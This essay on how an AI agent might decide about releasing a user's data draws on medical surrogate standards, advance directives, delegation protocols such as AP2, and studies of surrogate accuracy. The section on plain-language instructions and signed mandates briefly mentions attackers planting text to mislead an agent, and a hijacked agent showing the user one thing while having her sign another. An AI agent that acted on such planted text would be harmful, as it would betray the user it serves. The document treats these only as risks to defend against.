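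Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder go further and propose replacing substituted judgment. Under their "substituted interests" model, published in 2010, the surrogate decides what is good for this particular patient in light of the patient's values. The surrogate treats even an advance directive as evidence of what is good for the patient. Phillips and Wendler illustrate the difference with a Jehovah's Witness who wanted a life without blood products. The endorsed life approach rules out a transfusion. Under substituted interests, the surrogate weighs the patient's conviction against the years of life at stake, so a young patient might receive blood when an old one would not. Relias Media's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* reports that Sulmasy and Snyder said whether their model serves patients better would need study.

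The two approaches often agree, because what people want is usually good evidence of what is good for them. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) make this point about substituted judgment and best interests generally in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. The approaches give different answers for people with unusual convictions, who have the most to lose when somebody else weighs those convictions for them. A user who refuses on principle to let insurers see her data, and knowingly pays higher premiums as a result, needs an agent that will not consent to sharing the data to get her a discount.

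*Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) makes a more radical suggestion, which is to drop both standards. It separates surrogates who can report what the patient wanted from those who face a "genuine decision" of their own. This distinction is close to the one between an agent that applies a user's rule and one that decides for her. The proposal promotes honesty, since a surrogate who has little evidence of the patient's wishes cannot present the decision as the patient's choice. But a surrogate who faces a genuine decision still needs some basis for making it.

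### Supported decision-making

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, challenges the practice of deciding for others. Article 12 recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and obliges states to provide the support these people may need to exercise that capacity. Support can mean plain language, a trusted person who helps explain the options, or another way of communicating.

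In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention published an interpretation of Article 12 that rejects best interests as a standard for adults. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after significant efforts, the decider must use the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The decider starts from what the person has expressed, including by gesture or behaviour, and does not need to imagine a more competent version of the person. Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, notes that some patients who appear unconscious are covertly aware, and that their values may have changed since the injury. Graham therefore argues that surrogates should consider how these patients probably experience their condition now.

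Many psychiatrists and governments think the committee went too far. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015) that a complete ban on substitute decisions could endanger the health, liberty and even lives of people in a mental health crisis. When Canada ratified the convention, it declared that it understands Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. In 2019, the psychiatrist George Szmukler suggested resolving the disagreement by distinguishing a person's "will", meaning their deep and fairly stable commitments, from their "preferences", which may be inclinations of the moment. When the two conflict, Szmukler gives priority to the will.

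The objections from psychiatry have little force for an ordinary user, who has no impairment and needs only the relevant facts and a minute to think. Meera's agent could tell her what the lender wants, how much less would be enough, and that she might lose the loan if she refused the rest, and then she would decide. English law imposes a similar duty in section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act, which requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before treating them as unable to.

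Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. These matter for agents because a short summary can influence the reader's decision. Most people would quickly agree if told "The lender needs a few more details to finish your application", but that summary leaves out the information Meera needs.

### What Meera would click and what she would choose

Suppose the agent cannot reach Meera, and suppose its records show that she habitually clicks "yes". The standards now give different answers.

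| Standard | First reply to the lender | If the lender insists |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | Six months, once | No answer |
| What she would click | Twelve months, with monthly refreshes | Does not arise |
| What she would choose on reflection | Probably six months, once | Depends on how badly she needs the loan and whether she plans to leave her job |
| Her best interests | Six months, once | Depends on whether the loan is worth more to her than the extra exposure |

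The best-interests standard favours the minimum only while the minimum gets Meera the loan, because the loan is one of her interests too. If the lender insists on more, the agent has to weigh money against privacy, and there is no neutral way to compare them. Best interests and reflective choice can also lead to different decisions here. Meera might prefer to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate than let any lender watch her account for a year. An agent that follows her reflective choice would refuse, while one that follows a general view of her interests might take the cheaper loan.

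The larger gap is between clicking an option and actually choosing it. The usual wording of substituted judgment covers both, since either could be described as what Meera "would decide". A model trained on her clicks will predict her clicks, including those she makes when tired. Phillips and Wendler explain why a surrogate should not just repeat a person's typical decision. They describe a patient who often misjudged probabilities, or who fell for whichever option the doctor framed as avoiding harm. Making the same mistake on his behalf does not respect him, and reproducing Meera's inattention does not respect her either.

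Still, some people click "yes" because they have thought about it. A user may have decided years ago that her bank records are uninteresting and her time is limited, and have clicked "yes" for that reason ever since. An agent cannot distinguish her from a user who is merely tired by clicks alone, so it needs evidence of what each thinks of her own choices. In another of Phillips and Wendler's examples, a man under stress made medical decisions without regard to his family, then regretted it and apologised. Signs of a user's regret might include revoking access later, complaining about an app that kept her contacts, or refusing one of the few requests that were easy to understand.

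The reflective version also needs a definition, or it runs into the problem that Broström and colleagues identified. For data decisions, a workable definition is the answer the user would give if she knew who wanted the data, which data, why and for how long, knew whether less data would be enough, had a few minutes to think, and faced no design that nudged her. Everything else about her situation should stay the same, so if Meera needs the money by Friday, the agent should assume that she still does. An agent that also imagined her calmer, richer and more cautious would be acting on the wishes of a different person.

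Any reflective standard is risky because a designer can attribute almost anything to a user's better self. A privacy campaigner might build an agent that concludes everyone deeply wants secrecy, and an advertising company might build one that concludes the opposite. To limit this risk, a prediction of what the user would choose on reflection should never override what she actually says. Phillips and Wendler separate respect for liberty, which protects a competent adult's decision just because she made it, from support for the life she values. An unconscious patient can no longer make such decisions, but Meera can. If she says "yes" at midnight without reading the request, the agent can warn her, and if she says "yes" again it should send the records. Under the Mental Capacity Act, too, an unwise decision does not show that a person is unable to decide.

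### How far the medical analogy holds

Substituted judgment and best interests are weaker grounds for an agent to act alone than for a doctor treating an unconscious patient, because the agent can usually ask its user. The doctor relies on them out of necessity, whereas the agent mostly does so to save its user time. That is a good reason when the user has been answering prompts all day, but it is weaker than necessity. The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to consider whether that person is likely to regain it, in case the decision can wait. If an agent's user is only busy until lunch, the decision can probably wait.

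The same difference makes reflective substituted judgment a better measure of the agent's work. A designer can give a sample of users the full facts about a request, ask what they would choose, and compare their answers with the agent's decisions. Users can also say whether they want the agent to predict their choices at all. Refolo and colleagues report the objection that predictors may neglect how patients want decisions made for them, as opposed to which decisions they want. A doctor can rarely learn this once a patient is unconscious, but an agent can ask the user during setup.

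Medical decisions of this kind are rare and serious, while data decisions are frequent and mostly minor. A user may have answered hundreds of similar requests, whereas most incapacitated patients never faced a comparable choice while they were competent. This gives an agent more evidence for substituted judgment, but it is mainly evidence of habit, and users often grant more than they would on reflection. The choice of standard also matters less in many cases because the decisions are minor. Phillips and Wendler remark that there is no value in predicting which socks a patient would arbitrarily have picked, and many requests for data are similar. When the user would not care either way, the agent can release the minimum.

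However, small releases add up, which weakens the best-interests standard if the agent applies it one request at a time. Each monthly refresh of Meera's records looks harmless and might help to keep her lender happy. Together, the refreshes show when her salary stopped, what she cut back on and whom she borrowed from. Similarly, under the explanatory notes to the Mental Capacity Act, someone making care decisions for another person need not consult anyone about whether that person should watch television, but must consult when a series of minor decisions becomes significant as a whole. An agent should likewise weigh all the information each recipient has accumulated.

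An agent's maker may profit from the data the agent releases, whereas family members rarely work for the hospital. Relatives can still have conflicts of interest, such as an inheritance or the cost of care, and courts have guarded against them. In *Quinlan* the court required a hospital ethics committee to agree with the prognosis, partly because a committee could screen out cases with "less than worthy motivations of family or physician". But a relative decides for one patient, while a company that makes its agent slightly more likely to share data does so for every user at once, and no individual user would notice.

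This weakens the best-interests standard most, because that standard leaves so much to the decider's judgement. A company could sincerely believe that personalised offers benefit its users. The same problem weakens substituted judgment, as the early property cases suggest, because whoever benefits from a decision has a reason to believe "she would have said yes". Instructions are a stronger standard here, because an outsider can compare what the user said with what the agent did.

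The Mental Capacity Act also limits what attorneys can give away. An attorney who manages a donor's property may make gifts from it only to relatives and other people connected to the donor on customary occasions, such as weddings, or to charities that the donor supported or might have supported. The gifts must be reasonable in size. The attorney may be one of the recipients, but may not make generous gifts based only on a guess about the donor's wishes. An AI agent could have a similar limit on releases that benefit its maker, though fully resolving the conflict of interest requires a duty of loyalty.

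The data a user shares often concerns other people. Meera's bank records might show her sister's loan repayments, a flatmate's rent and the name of a therapist. All three medical standards are about the principal, so none protects these people directly. Best interests and the endorsed life approach protect them indirectly, by counting their interests to the extent that Meera cares about them. She may care a great deal about her sister but not at all about the flatmate. A prediction from her clicks protects them even less, because the consent screens she clicked through probably never mentioned either of them.

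Medical ethicists have argued about other people's interests mainly in the opposite direction. The philosopher John Hardwig, for example, contends that a family's legitimate interests should sometimes count against what the patient would want, since the family has to live with the decision. With data, the other people are usually absent and have no say, so their interests should limit what the agent may release under any standard. Meera would face the same limit if she answered in person, because she cannot waive her sister's privacy. Besides choosing a standard, an agent could remove other people's names before it sends the records, if the lender accepts them in that form.

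## Recording the user's wishes in advance

Meera's agent would have an easier task if she had said beforehand what to do when a lender insists on more records than it needs. Patients have been able to leave similar instructions about their care since California passed the first law on them in 1976, so medicine has decades of evidence on how well they work.

### The record of living wills

In a living will, a person states which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) reviewed the research on these documents and concluded that the campaign to promote them had failed. It argued that for living wills to work, people must write them, know what they will want, and express it clearly. The document must then reach whoever makes the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. The review found problems at every step.

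Only about 18% of Americans had a living will, and ignorance does not explain why. In one study, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Many people prefer to leave the decision to others. In two large studies, 71% and 78% of patients wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, even if that meant setting aside their own preferences. Living wills have become more common since then, but after forty years of encouragement only about 29% of American adults had one, according to a 2017 review in *Health Affairs*.

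People who do write instructions often change their minds. Across eleven studies, 29% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years. Preferences also depend on how the choice is described. Of 201 elderly people, 12% chose a treatment when researchers described it negatively, and 30% chose the same treatment when they described it positively. More than three quarters changed their answer at least once.

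Successive designs of the living will form have failed. Early forms were too general to settle much. Detailed questionnaires replaced them, but covered more situations than patients could understand. Then came the "values history", a long account of the patient's beliefs from which doctors were supposed to infer the patient's wishes. When Schneider asked people what was in their own living wills, they usually answered, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

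Even a clear living will could get lost. Of 182 hospital patients who had completed one, only 16% had the form in their charts. When doctors did have the form, they and the family rarely thought the patient was ill enough for it to apply until death was so close that treatment already seemed pointless.

Later evidence is more favorable to living wills. Silveira and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that 83% of patients who had asked for limited care in a living will received it. But many dying patients receive limited care without having asked for it, so some of the 83% would probably have received it even without a living will.

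An agent's standing instructions, including ordinary privacy settings, have to meet the same conditions. Some are easier for software to meet, because the agent always has access to the instructions and can ask every few months whether they still hold. Others are just as hard. Most users will probably never write any instructions, so most decisions will follow the product's defaults. The setup screen will also influence the users who do write them. "Should your agent protect your bank records?" and "Should your agent share what lenders need to give you a better rate?" are about the same setting, but would surely get different answers.

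As an exception, Fagerlin and Schneider could imagine recommending a living will to a patient whose condition is plain, whose crisis is imminent, and whose preferences are specific and strong. Few healthy people who fill in a form are in that position, but a user about to send an agent on an errand often is. This is a good reason to collect instructions at the start of a task, when the user knows roughly what is coming, and to rely less on settings the user chose two years ago.

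### Three forms of instruction

Meera could instruct her agent in any of these ways:

- A rule: "Never share more than six months of my bank records."
- A statement of values: "Lenders may know what I earn, but I don't want anyone watching my account after they have decided. I would pay a little more interest to avoid that."
- A limited mandate: "For this loan application only, you may send this lender one copy of up to six months of statements from my current account. This permission ends on Friday at 6 p.m. If the lender wants more, ask me."

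The rule is the easiest to enforce, because ordinary software can count months. But it leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each release or to the total. If the lender took six months of records in January and another six in July, it would hold a year of them, though neither release would have broken the rule. Rules also become less suitable as circumstances change. Meera may have been thinking of credit cards when she wrote this one, and a mortgage lender might have a good reason to ask for twelve months.

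The statement of values is the only one of the three that helps the agent decide on its own what to do if the lender insists. It suggests that Meera would rather borrow elsewhere at a slightly higher rate, but it doesn't specify how much higher. Fagerlin and Schneider criticized values histories for the same vagueness, quoting Justice Holmes's remark that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases." Researchers have tested how far such statements improve an AI model's predictions, but even a good model has to estimate what "a little more" means.

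Plain language is also a weak safeguard. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, point out that a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts, and that an attacker can plant text that misleads the model interpreting such a phrase. They recommend that the user write a wish in ordinary words, a language model translate it into a formal rule about which data and tools the agent may use, and the user check the translation. The model might turn Meera's statement into "no recurring access to bank accounts", which she could check at a glance. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation and that longer policies are harder to check.

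The mandate is clear because it is narrow, and it stays current because it expires soon. However, Meera needs a new one for every errand, which is tolerable for a loan but impractical for cookie banners. She could sensibly use a few standing rules for routine requests and a mandate for any decision where a mistake would matter to her.

### How a mandate is made and checked

A bank or lender can't rely on an instruction that only the agent can see. Many services let an app into a user's account through OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the "allow access to your calendar" screen. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, explains that OAuth assumes a person consents when the app asks for access, and that there is a single step of delegation, from one app to one service. If OAuth is used unmodified for agents, the agent either replays the user's own credentials and so passes for the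 user, or holds a credential that gives it far too much access.

South and colleagues propose to extend OAuth, and the related OpenID Connect protocol for signing in, with proof of who delegated what to whom. Applied to Meera's loan, their scheme would work like this:

1. Meera signs in to an identity provider, such as the company that runs her email account. The provider issues a signed token with information about her.
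2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's maker does so in the background. The agent gets a token of its own, with a unique identifier and possibly a description of its abilities and limits.
3. Meera signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It also states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether she has revoked it.
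4. The agent presents the tokens to Meera's bank and asks for the records.
5. The bank checks that the first two tokens are genuine, that Meera signed the third, and that it is still valid. It then checks that the request is within the limits, and releases the records only if everything matches.

The lender can make the same checks before it negotiates with the agent. One drawback is that the identity provider could track which services the agent visits and build a profile of Meera, even while protecting her from everyone else.

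The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. It uses two linked mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. If the user is present, she approves the final purchase herself. If she will be away, she approves an "open" mandate that sets conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the open mandate to contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's conditions for the goods, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment against her conditions for paying. The merchant returns a receipt for the purchase, and a signed receipt for the payment follows once the merchant's payment processor has accepted or rejected the payment. The mandates and receipts can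 serve as evidence in a dispute.

The user must approve the mandate on a screen that no language model controls. Otherwise, an agent that had misinterpreted her request, or that an attacker had taken over, could show her one thing and have her sign another. The agent still drafts the mandate. According to the AP2 overview, it must state its interpretation of her request, which she then confirms, for example with a fingerprint.

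AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a worked sample that would need only small changes to suit Meera.

| Part of the mandate | Sample payment | Meera's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One named merchant | One named lender |
| Limit | Up to $200 | Up to six months of statements |
| Repetition | One purchase | One copy, no monthly refresh |
| Task | One order | This loan application |
| Agent | Identified by its public key | The same |
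| Expiry | One hour after signing | Friday at 6 p.m. |

AP2 does not define any limits for bank records, but developers can add new kinds of limit if they specify the fields and how to test them. India's account aggregators already use a signed record of this type for financial data.

AP2 accepts a signature from either the user or an agent provider on a list that the recipient trusts. In the sample, the key that signs the open mandate is labelled as the provider's. When the provider signs, the recipient relies on it to report truthfully that the user agreed. If the provider has an interest in the release, its word should not be the only evidence of the user's consent.

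The other question is who gets to see the limits. AP2 keeps the spending limit in the payment mandate, which the merchant does not have to check, so the merchant need not learn how much the buyer would have paid. The same reasoning suggests showing Meera's six-month limit to her bank but hiding it from the lender, which might otherwise ask for all six months when three would do. But hiding the limit weakens her position in a dispute over apparent authority, because a lender that had seen it could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent could agree to twelve months. Hiding the limit still seems better, since the bank can enforce it anyway.

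### Where the formats stand in 2026

South and colleagues' scheme is still a proposal, although it builds on widely used protocols. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token carries a chain of delegation that a recipient can verify, and that a draft standard for one is at an early stage. The gap matters whenever one agent hands part of a job to another, a case that the current version of AP2 does not cover.

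Payment mandates are further along. In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group will develop it further alongside a framework from Mastercard. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) says the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised an agent to do.

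Agents are already spending money. Visa and Mastercard have processed live payments from agents since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping is the most common use of Meta's Muse, with purchases averaging over $200. Yet in September Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the basic question of who or what is behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it, was unresolved.

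European digital identity wallets could be part of the answer. A wallet is a phone app that holds attestations, which are statements about the owner signed by an issuer, such as proof of age or a professional licence. The owner can show one without revealing the others. The EU's 2024 regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet. It also lists "powers and mandates to represent natural or legal persons" among the attributes that issuers must be able to verify against official records. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European pilot project, see the wallets as the foundation of trust for AI agents.

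So far this is mostly an aspiration. The regulation was written for human representatives, and it requires the wallet to stay under its owner's sole control, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that acts while the owner sleeps. It would be more natural for Meera to use the wallet once, to prove her identity when she signs the mandate.

### Terms that the user proposes

Under standard 7012 from the engineers' association IEEE (2026), the person offers privacy terms and the company accepts or declines them, which reverses the usual order. Meera would choose from a short public list of standard agreements kept by a neutral non-profit. The strictest agreement in the sample list, SD-BASE, permits a company to deliver the service and nothing else. Others also permit analytics, tracking, profiling or sharing anonymised data.

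The user's agent presents her preferred agreement when it first deals with a company. The company can accept it, reject it, or reply with one alternative from the list. If she has already approved the alternative, both sides' agents sign it and keep identical copies. Otherwise the exchange ends, and her agent records the refusal. Because the company gets only one counter-offer and does not know her second choice, it has some reason to ask for less than it would like.

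IEEE 7012 also requires the person's agent to be responsible "exclusively to that person", which few of the payment documents address. But its terms are too general for Meera's loan, because the sample agreements deliberately leave out which data each purpose requires. SD-BASE would forbid the lender to profile her for other purposes, but the lender could still insist that its service requires twelve months of statements.

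The standard is voluntary, and so far it has attracted more interest than use. It came out in January 2026, and in May its supporters were still looking for organisations that might deploy it, according to CPDP's conference workshop notice, *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*. Companies that profit from tracking have little reason to sign up unless regulators or large numbers of customers press them to.

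### What a mandate leaves open

In AP2's worked example, the user authorizes up to $200, and thirteen seconds later the agent commits $199. Every check passes because the merchant is the right one, the one-hour time limit has not expired, and the amount is under $200. No check covers whether another offer was better or whether the user would have thought $199 too much for the goods. An agent that treats the spending limit as a target, rather than as the most the user will tolerate, can obey every mandate and still serve the user badly.

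Meera's mandate leaves the agent similar discretion. It allows up to six months of statements, so the agent has to decide whether to start with three. It names one lender but doesn't say what to do if that lender's website starts to look fraudulent. The signature shows only that someone approved the screen with Meera's phone or login, and people who have been approving things all day may not have read it.

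A mandate also gives the user less control over shared data than over payments. A card issuer can block a payment over the limit and can often reverse one that went wrong. Meera's bank can refuse to release a seventh month of records, but once the lender has the first six, the mandate cannot stop the lender from copying them or passing them on. South and colleagues acknowledge that some limits depend on the other party to enforce them.

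Longer mandates would have the same problems as detailed living-will questionnaires. Fagerlin and Schneider preferred a power of attorney, in which the patient names someone to decide, because that person will know more at the time of the decision than the patient could know in advance. Meera's agent has the same advantage, because it sees the lender's actual request. Her mandate told it to ask her if the lender wanted more. If it cannot reach her by Friday, it can either keep to six months and perhaps lose the loan, or exceed its authority based on a guess about what she would say.

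## How accurately human surrogates predict patients' choices

Whether Meera's agent should ever act on a guess about what she would say depends partly on how accurate such guesses can be. American courts have let relatives guess on behalf of patients since the 1970s, and researchers have spent decades testing those guesses. The usual summary is that surrogates are right about two thirds of the time. That figure is well supported, but it is a poor guide to how much surrogates know about the people they decide for.

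### The standard experiment

Researchers test surrogates' predictions with patients who can still answer, because an unconscious patient cannot say what he wants. The patient reads a hypothetical scenario in which he could no longer decide, and says whether he would want a particular treatment. His surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, reads the same scenario separately and predicts his answer. Surrogate accuracy is the share of predictions that match the patients' answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) reproduces a typical scenario, in which the patient has been in a coma for months after a major stroke and cannot breathe without a machine.

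*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired responses. The predictions matched the patients' answers 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's preferences.

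Later studies have found similar averages. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed work published since 1991 and found a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. The highest and lowest results both come from one experiment with only 14 pairs, in which accuracy was 100% among surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and 33% among those who had only heard a description. The experiment is far too small to rely on, but it suggests that some surrogates predict wrongly because they cannot picture the condition, even if they know the patient well.

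Patients tend to overestimate how accurately surrogates predict their choices. Seckler, Meier and colleagues (1991), in *Substituted judgment*, asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. Of the patients, 87% thought their family would represent their wishes accurately, and 90% thought their doctor would. Agreement between the patients' answers and their families' and doctors' predictions ranged from 59% to 88%. Only 16% of patients had ever discussed resuscitation with their family, and 7% with their doctor.

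### Why raw agreement misleads

Seckler and colleagues concluded that neither relatives nor doctors predicted patients' wishes adequately, despite an agreement rate of 88%. Most of the patients wanted resuscitation in both scenarios, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would also have scored well. The 68% figure has the same problem. If 68% of patients want a treatment, a stranger who always answers "yes" will be right 68% of the time.

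Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each side said "yes" as often as it actually does but the two sets of answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose patients and surrogates agree in 68% of cases, and each group says "yes" 60% of the time. By chance, both would say "yes" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and "no" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected agreement, Pe, is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.33, which means the surrogates' accuracy is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each group said "yes" 80% of the time, Pe would be 0.68, and the same 68% agreement would give a kappa of zero.

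A study of emergency patients in Michigan, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how much difference this makes. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients who had come in for something other than a stroke, and a relative or friend of each. Each patient and surrogate made four choices about treatment for an imagined stroke. The standard treatment was a drug that dissolves clots, and the alternatives were no treatment, a procedure to remove the clot, and two kinds of clinical trial. The second trial was "adaptive", meaning it would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the patients' most common answer, calculated from the study's counts.

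| Standard drug or… | Surrogates' agreement | Most common answer every time | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Ordinary trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The fixed answer did better than the surrogates every time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the fixed answer depends on knowing what most patients said, which was hard to foresee for the adaptive trial. Bryant and colleagues also think kappa understates the surrogates' accuracy. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a handful of mismatches can bring kappa close to zero. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.96, 0.87 and 0.63 for the first three choices but also about zero for the last.

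AC1 reflects that most of these patients would have received the treatment they wanted. Kappa is closer to measuring whether the surrogates knew anything particular about them, and the raw counts show this even more clearly. Patients with unusual preferences had little chance of getting what they wanted through a surrogate. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug, two of the 19 who wanted clot removal, and nine of the 43 who wanted to join the ordinary trial.

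An agent could also score well without predicting individual users' choices. If 90 out of 100 borrowers would send a lender six months of bank records, an agent that always sends them is right 90% of the time, but it wrongly shares the records of the ten who would have objected. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, so a designer also needs to compare the agent with the best fixed answer and count its results separately for users who would have refused.

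In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over with their partners' own answers. Respondents predicted the exact answer between 35% and 81% of the time, depending on the question. They did best, at 81%, on whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment after an accident or stroke with little hope of recovering the ability to decide. But 94.6% of the sample would forgo it, so guessing "forgo" for everybody would have been more accurate. Part of the gap arises because about a tenth of respondents said they had no idea.

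### Whether talking about it helps

Some evidence supports advising families to discuss the patient's wishes in detail. In *The Accuracy of Substituted Judgments in Patients with Terminal Diagnoses*, Sulmasy and colleagues (1998) studied 300 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates were right 66% of the time on average. Clayton and colleagues report that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times higher when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that would mean being right about 74% of the time.

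But couples who have detailed conversations about dying may already understand each other better, and a randomised trial avoids that problem. Peter Ditto and colleagues ran one with 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and their chosen surrogates (*Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*, 2001). A control group of surrogates predicted the patients' choices without help. The others first read an advance directive the patient had completed, either a set of choices about specific scenarios or a statement of values, and half of them also discussed it with the patient. None of these four approaches significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment in the study.

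The trial is the better evidence on whether a conversation causes better predictions. It tested single structured sessions, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from years of candid talk. Still, the largest study in Clayton and colleagues' review, by Moorman in 2008, also found that no form of planning was associated with fewer errors, although fewer surrogates said they were unsure when patients had discussed their wishes. It included 2,750 pairs, more than all 16 studies in the 2006 review combined.

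Talking may therefore make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. In the Swiss study, more than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who said they knew their partner's general end-of-life wishes "very well" scored only about two thirds of a point higher, on an eleven-point score, than those who said they knew little. Surrogates in the Michigan study were least sure and least accurate about the adaptive trial. They still rated their certainty about that choice at 7.5 out of 10, although they matched the patient less than half the time.

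Given the disappointing result for values statements, if the designer of Meera's agent asks her for a paragraph about her attitude to lenders, the designer should test whether it improves the agent's predictions rather than assume that it does.

### Surrogates who project their own wishes

When surrogates lack information, many seem to rely on what they would want themselves, a tendency psychologists call projection. Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues found in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001) that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own treatment wishes than to those of the person they were predicting for.

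Projection can help when a surrogate has no other evidence. Spouses often think alike, so a wife may predict her husband's choice better by consulting her own view than by guessing at random. Projection fails where the two people differ. In a 2017 study of 235 pairs that Clayton and colleagues include, surrogates were more likely to be wrong when they and the patient rated the quality of life in an imagined illness differently. Their accuracy was 71% for severe dementia but only 36% for stroke.

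A surrogate can also make a different decision from the one they predict the patient would make. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, recruited 153 British adults in relationships and asked them to consider a burdensome treatment without which the patient would die. The chance of full recovery fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and if the treatment failed, the patient would be left bedbound or unaware. Each participant chose for themselves, predicted their partner's choice, and decided on their partner's behalf.

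Participants predicted that their partners would stop accepting treatment at about the same chance of recovery as they would themselves. When deciding for their partners, however, they leaned further toward keeping the partner alive, accepting treatment until the chance of recovery was nearly five percentage points lower than the point at which they expected the partner to refuse. Nobody asked the partners what they would choose, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions were right.

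Earlier interviews help to explain this. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux et al., 2020) reports that surrogates believed the decision should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. A husband who can't bring himself to refuse treatment for his wife is failing to apply substituted judgment, but for a reason most people would forgive. That excuse does not apply to an AI agent, whose designer can record its predictions separately from its actions and find out which went wrong.

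### How long patients' preferences last

A surrogate's correct prediction can become wrong if the patient's wishes change. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable data on how stable patients' wishes were over time. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients changed their minds less than older people without serious illness, and wishes to forgo treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it.

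A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of those studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

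Some of that rise comes from how Murali and colleagues counted. They classed patients as unstable if they changed their answer at least once, even if they later returned to the original, so patients who answered seven times had more chances to be counted than those who answered twice. But the result suggests that earlier studies, many of which asked only twice, missed many changes of mind. Patients' answers often changed along with their health, mood or understanding of their illness.

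Patients' preferences can change quickly. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues followed 104 patients whom doctors expected to live six months or less. After a month, 81% had the same preference, and 68% kept it throughout the follow-up, which lasted up to three months. Surrogates' average accuracy also happens to be 68%, but that figure measures something different.

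Changes in patients' answers over months probably don't explain the errors in the standard experiment, where patient and surrogate usually answer at around the same time, but they matter when someone uses the prediction later. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts 68% of a patient's present answers, and 20% of the patient's answers reverse within a year, independently of the surrogate's errors. A year later, the surrogate's predictions are still right on 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544 of the questions. On another 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064, the patient has switched to the answer the surrogate wrongly predicted. Together, these give an accuracy of about 61%. Someone who had known all the patient's original answers would score 80%.

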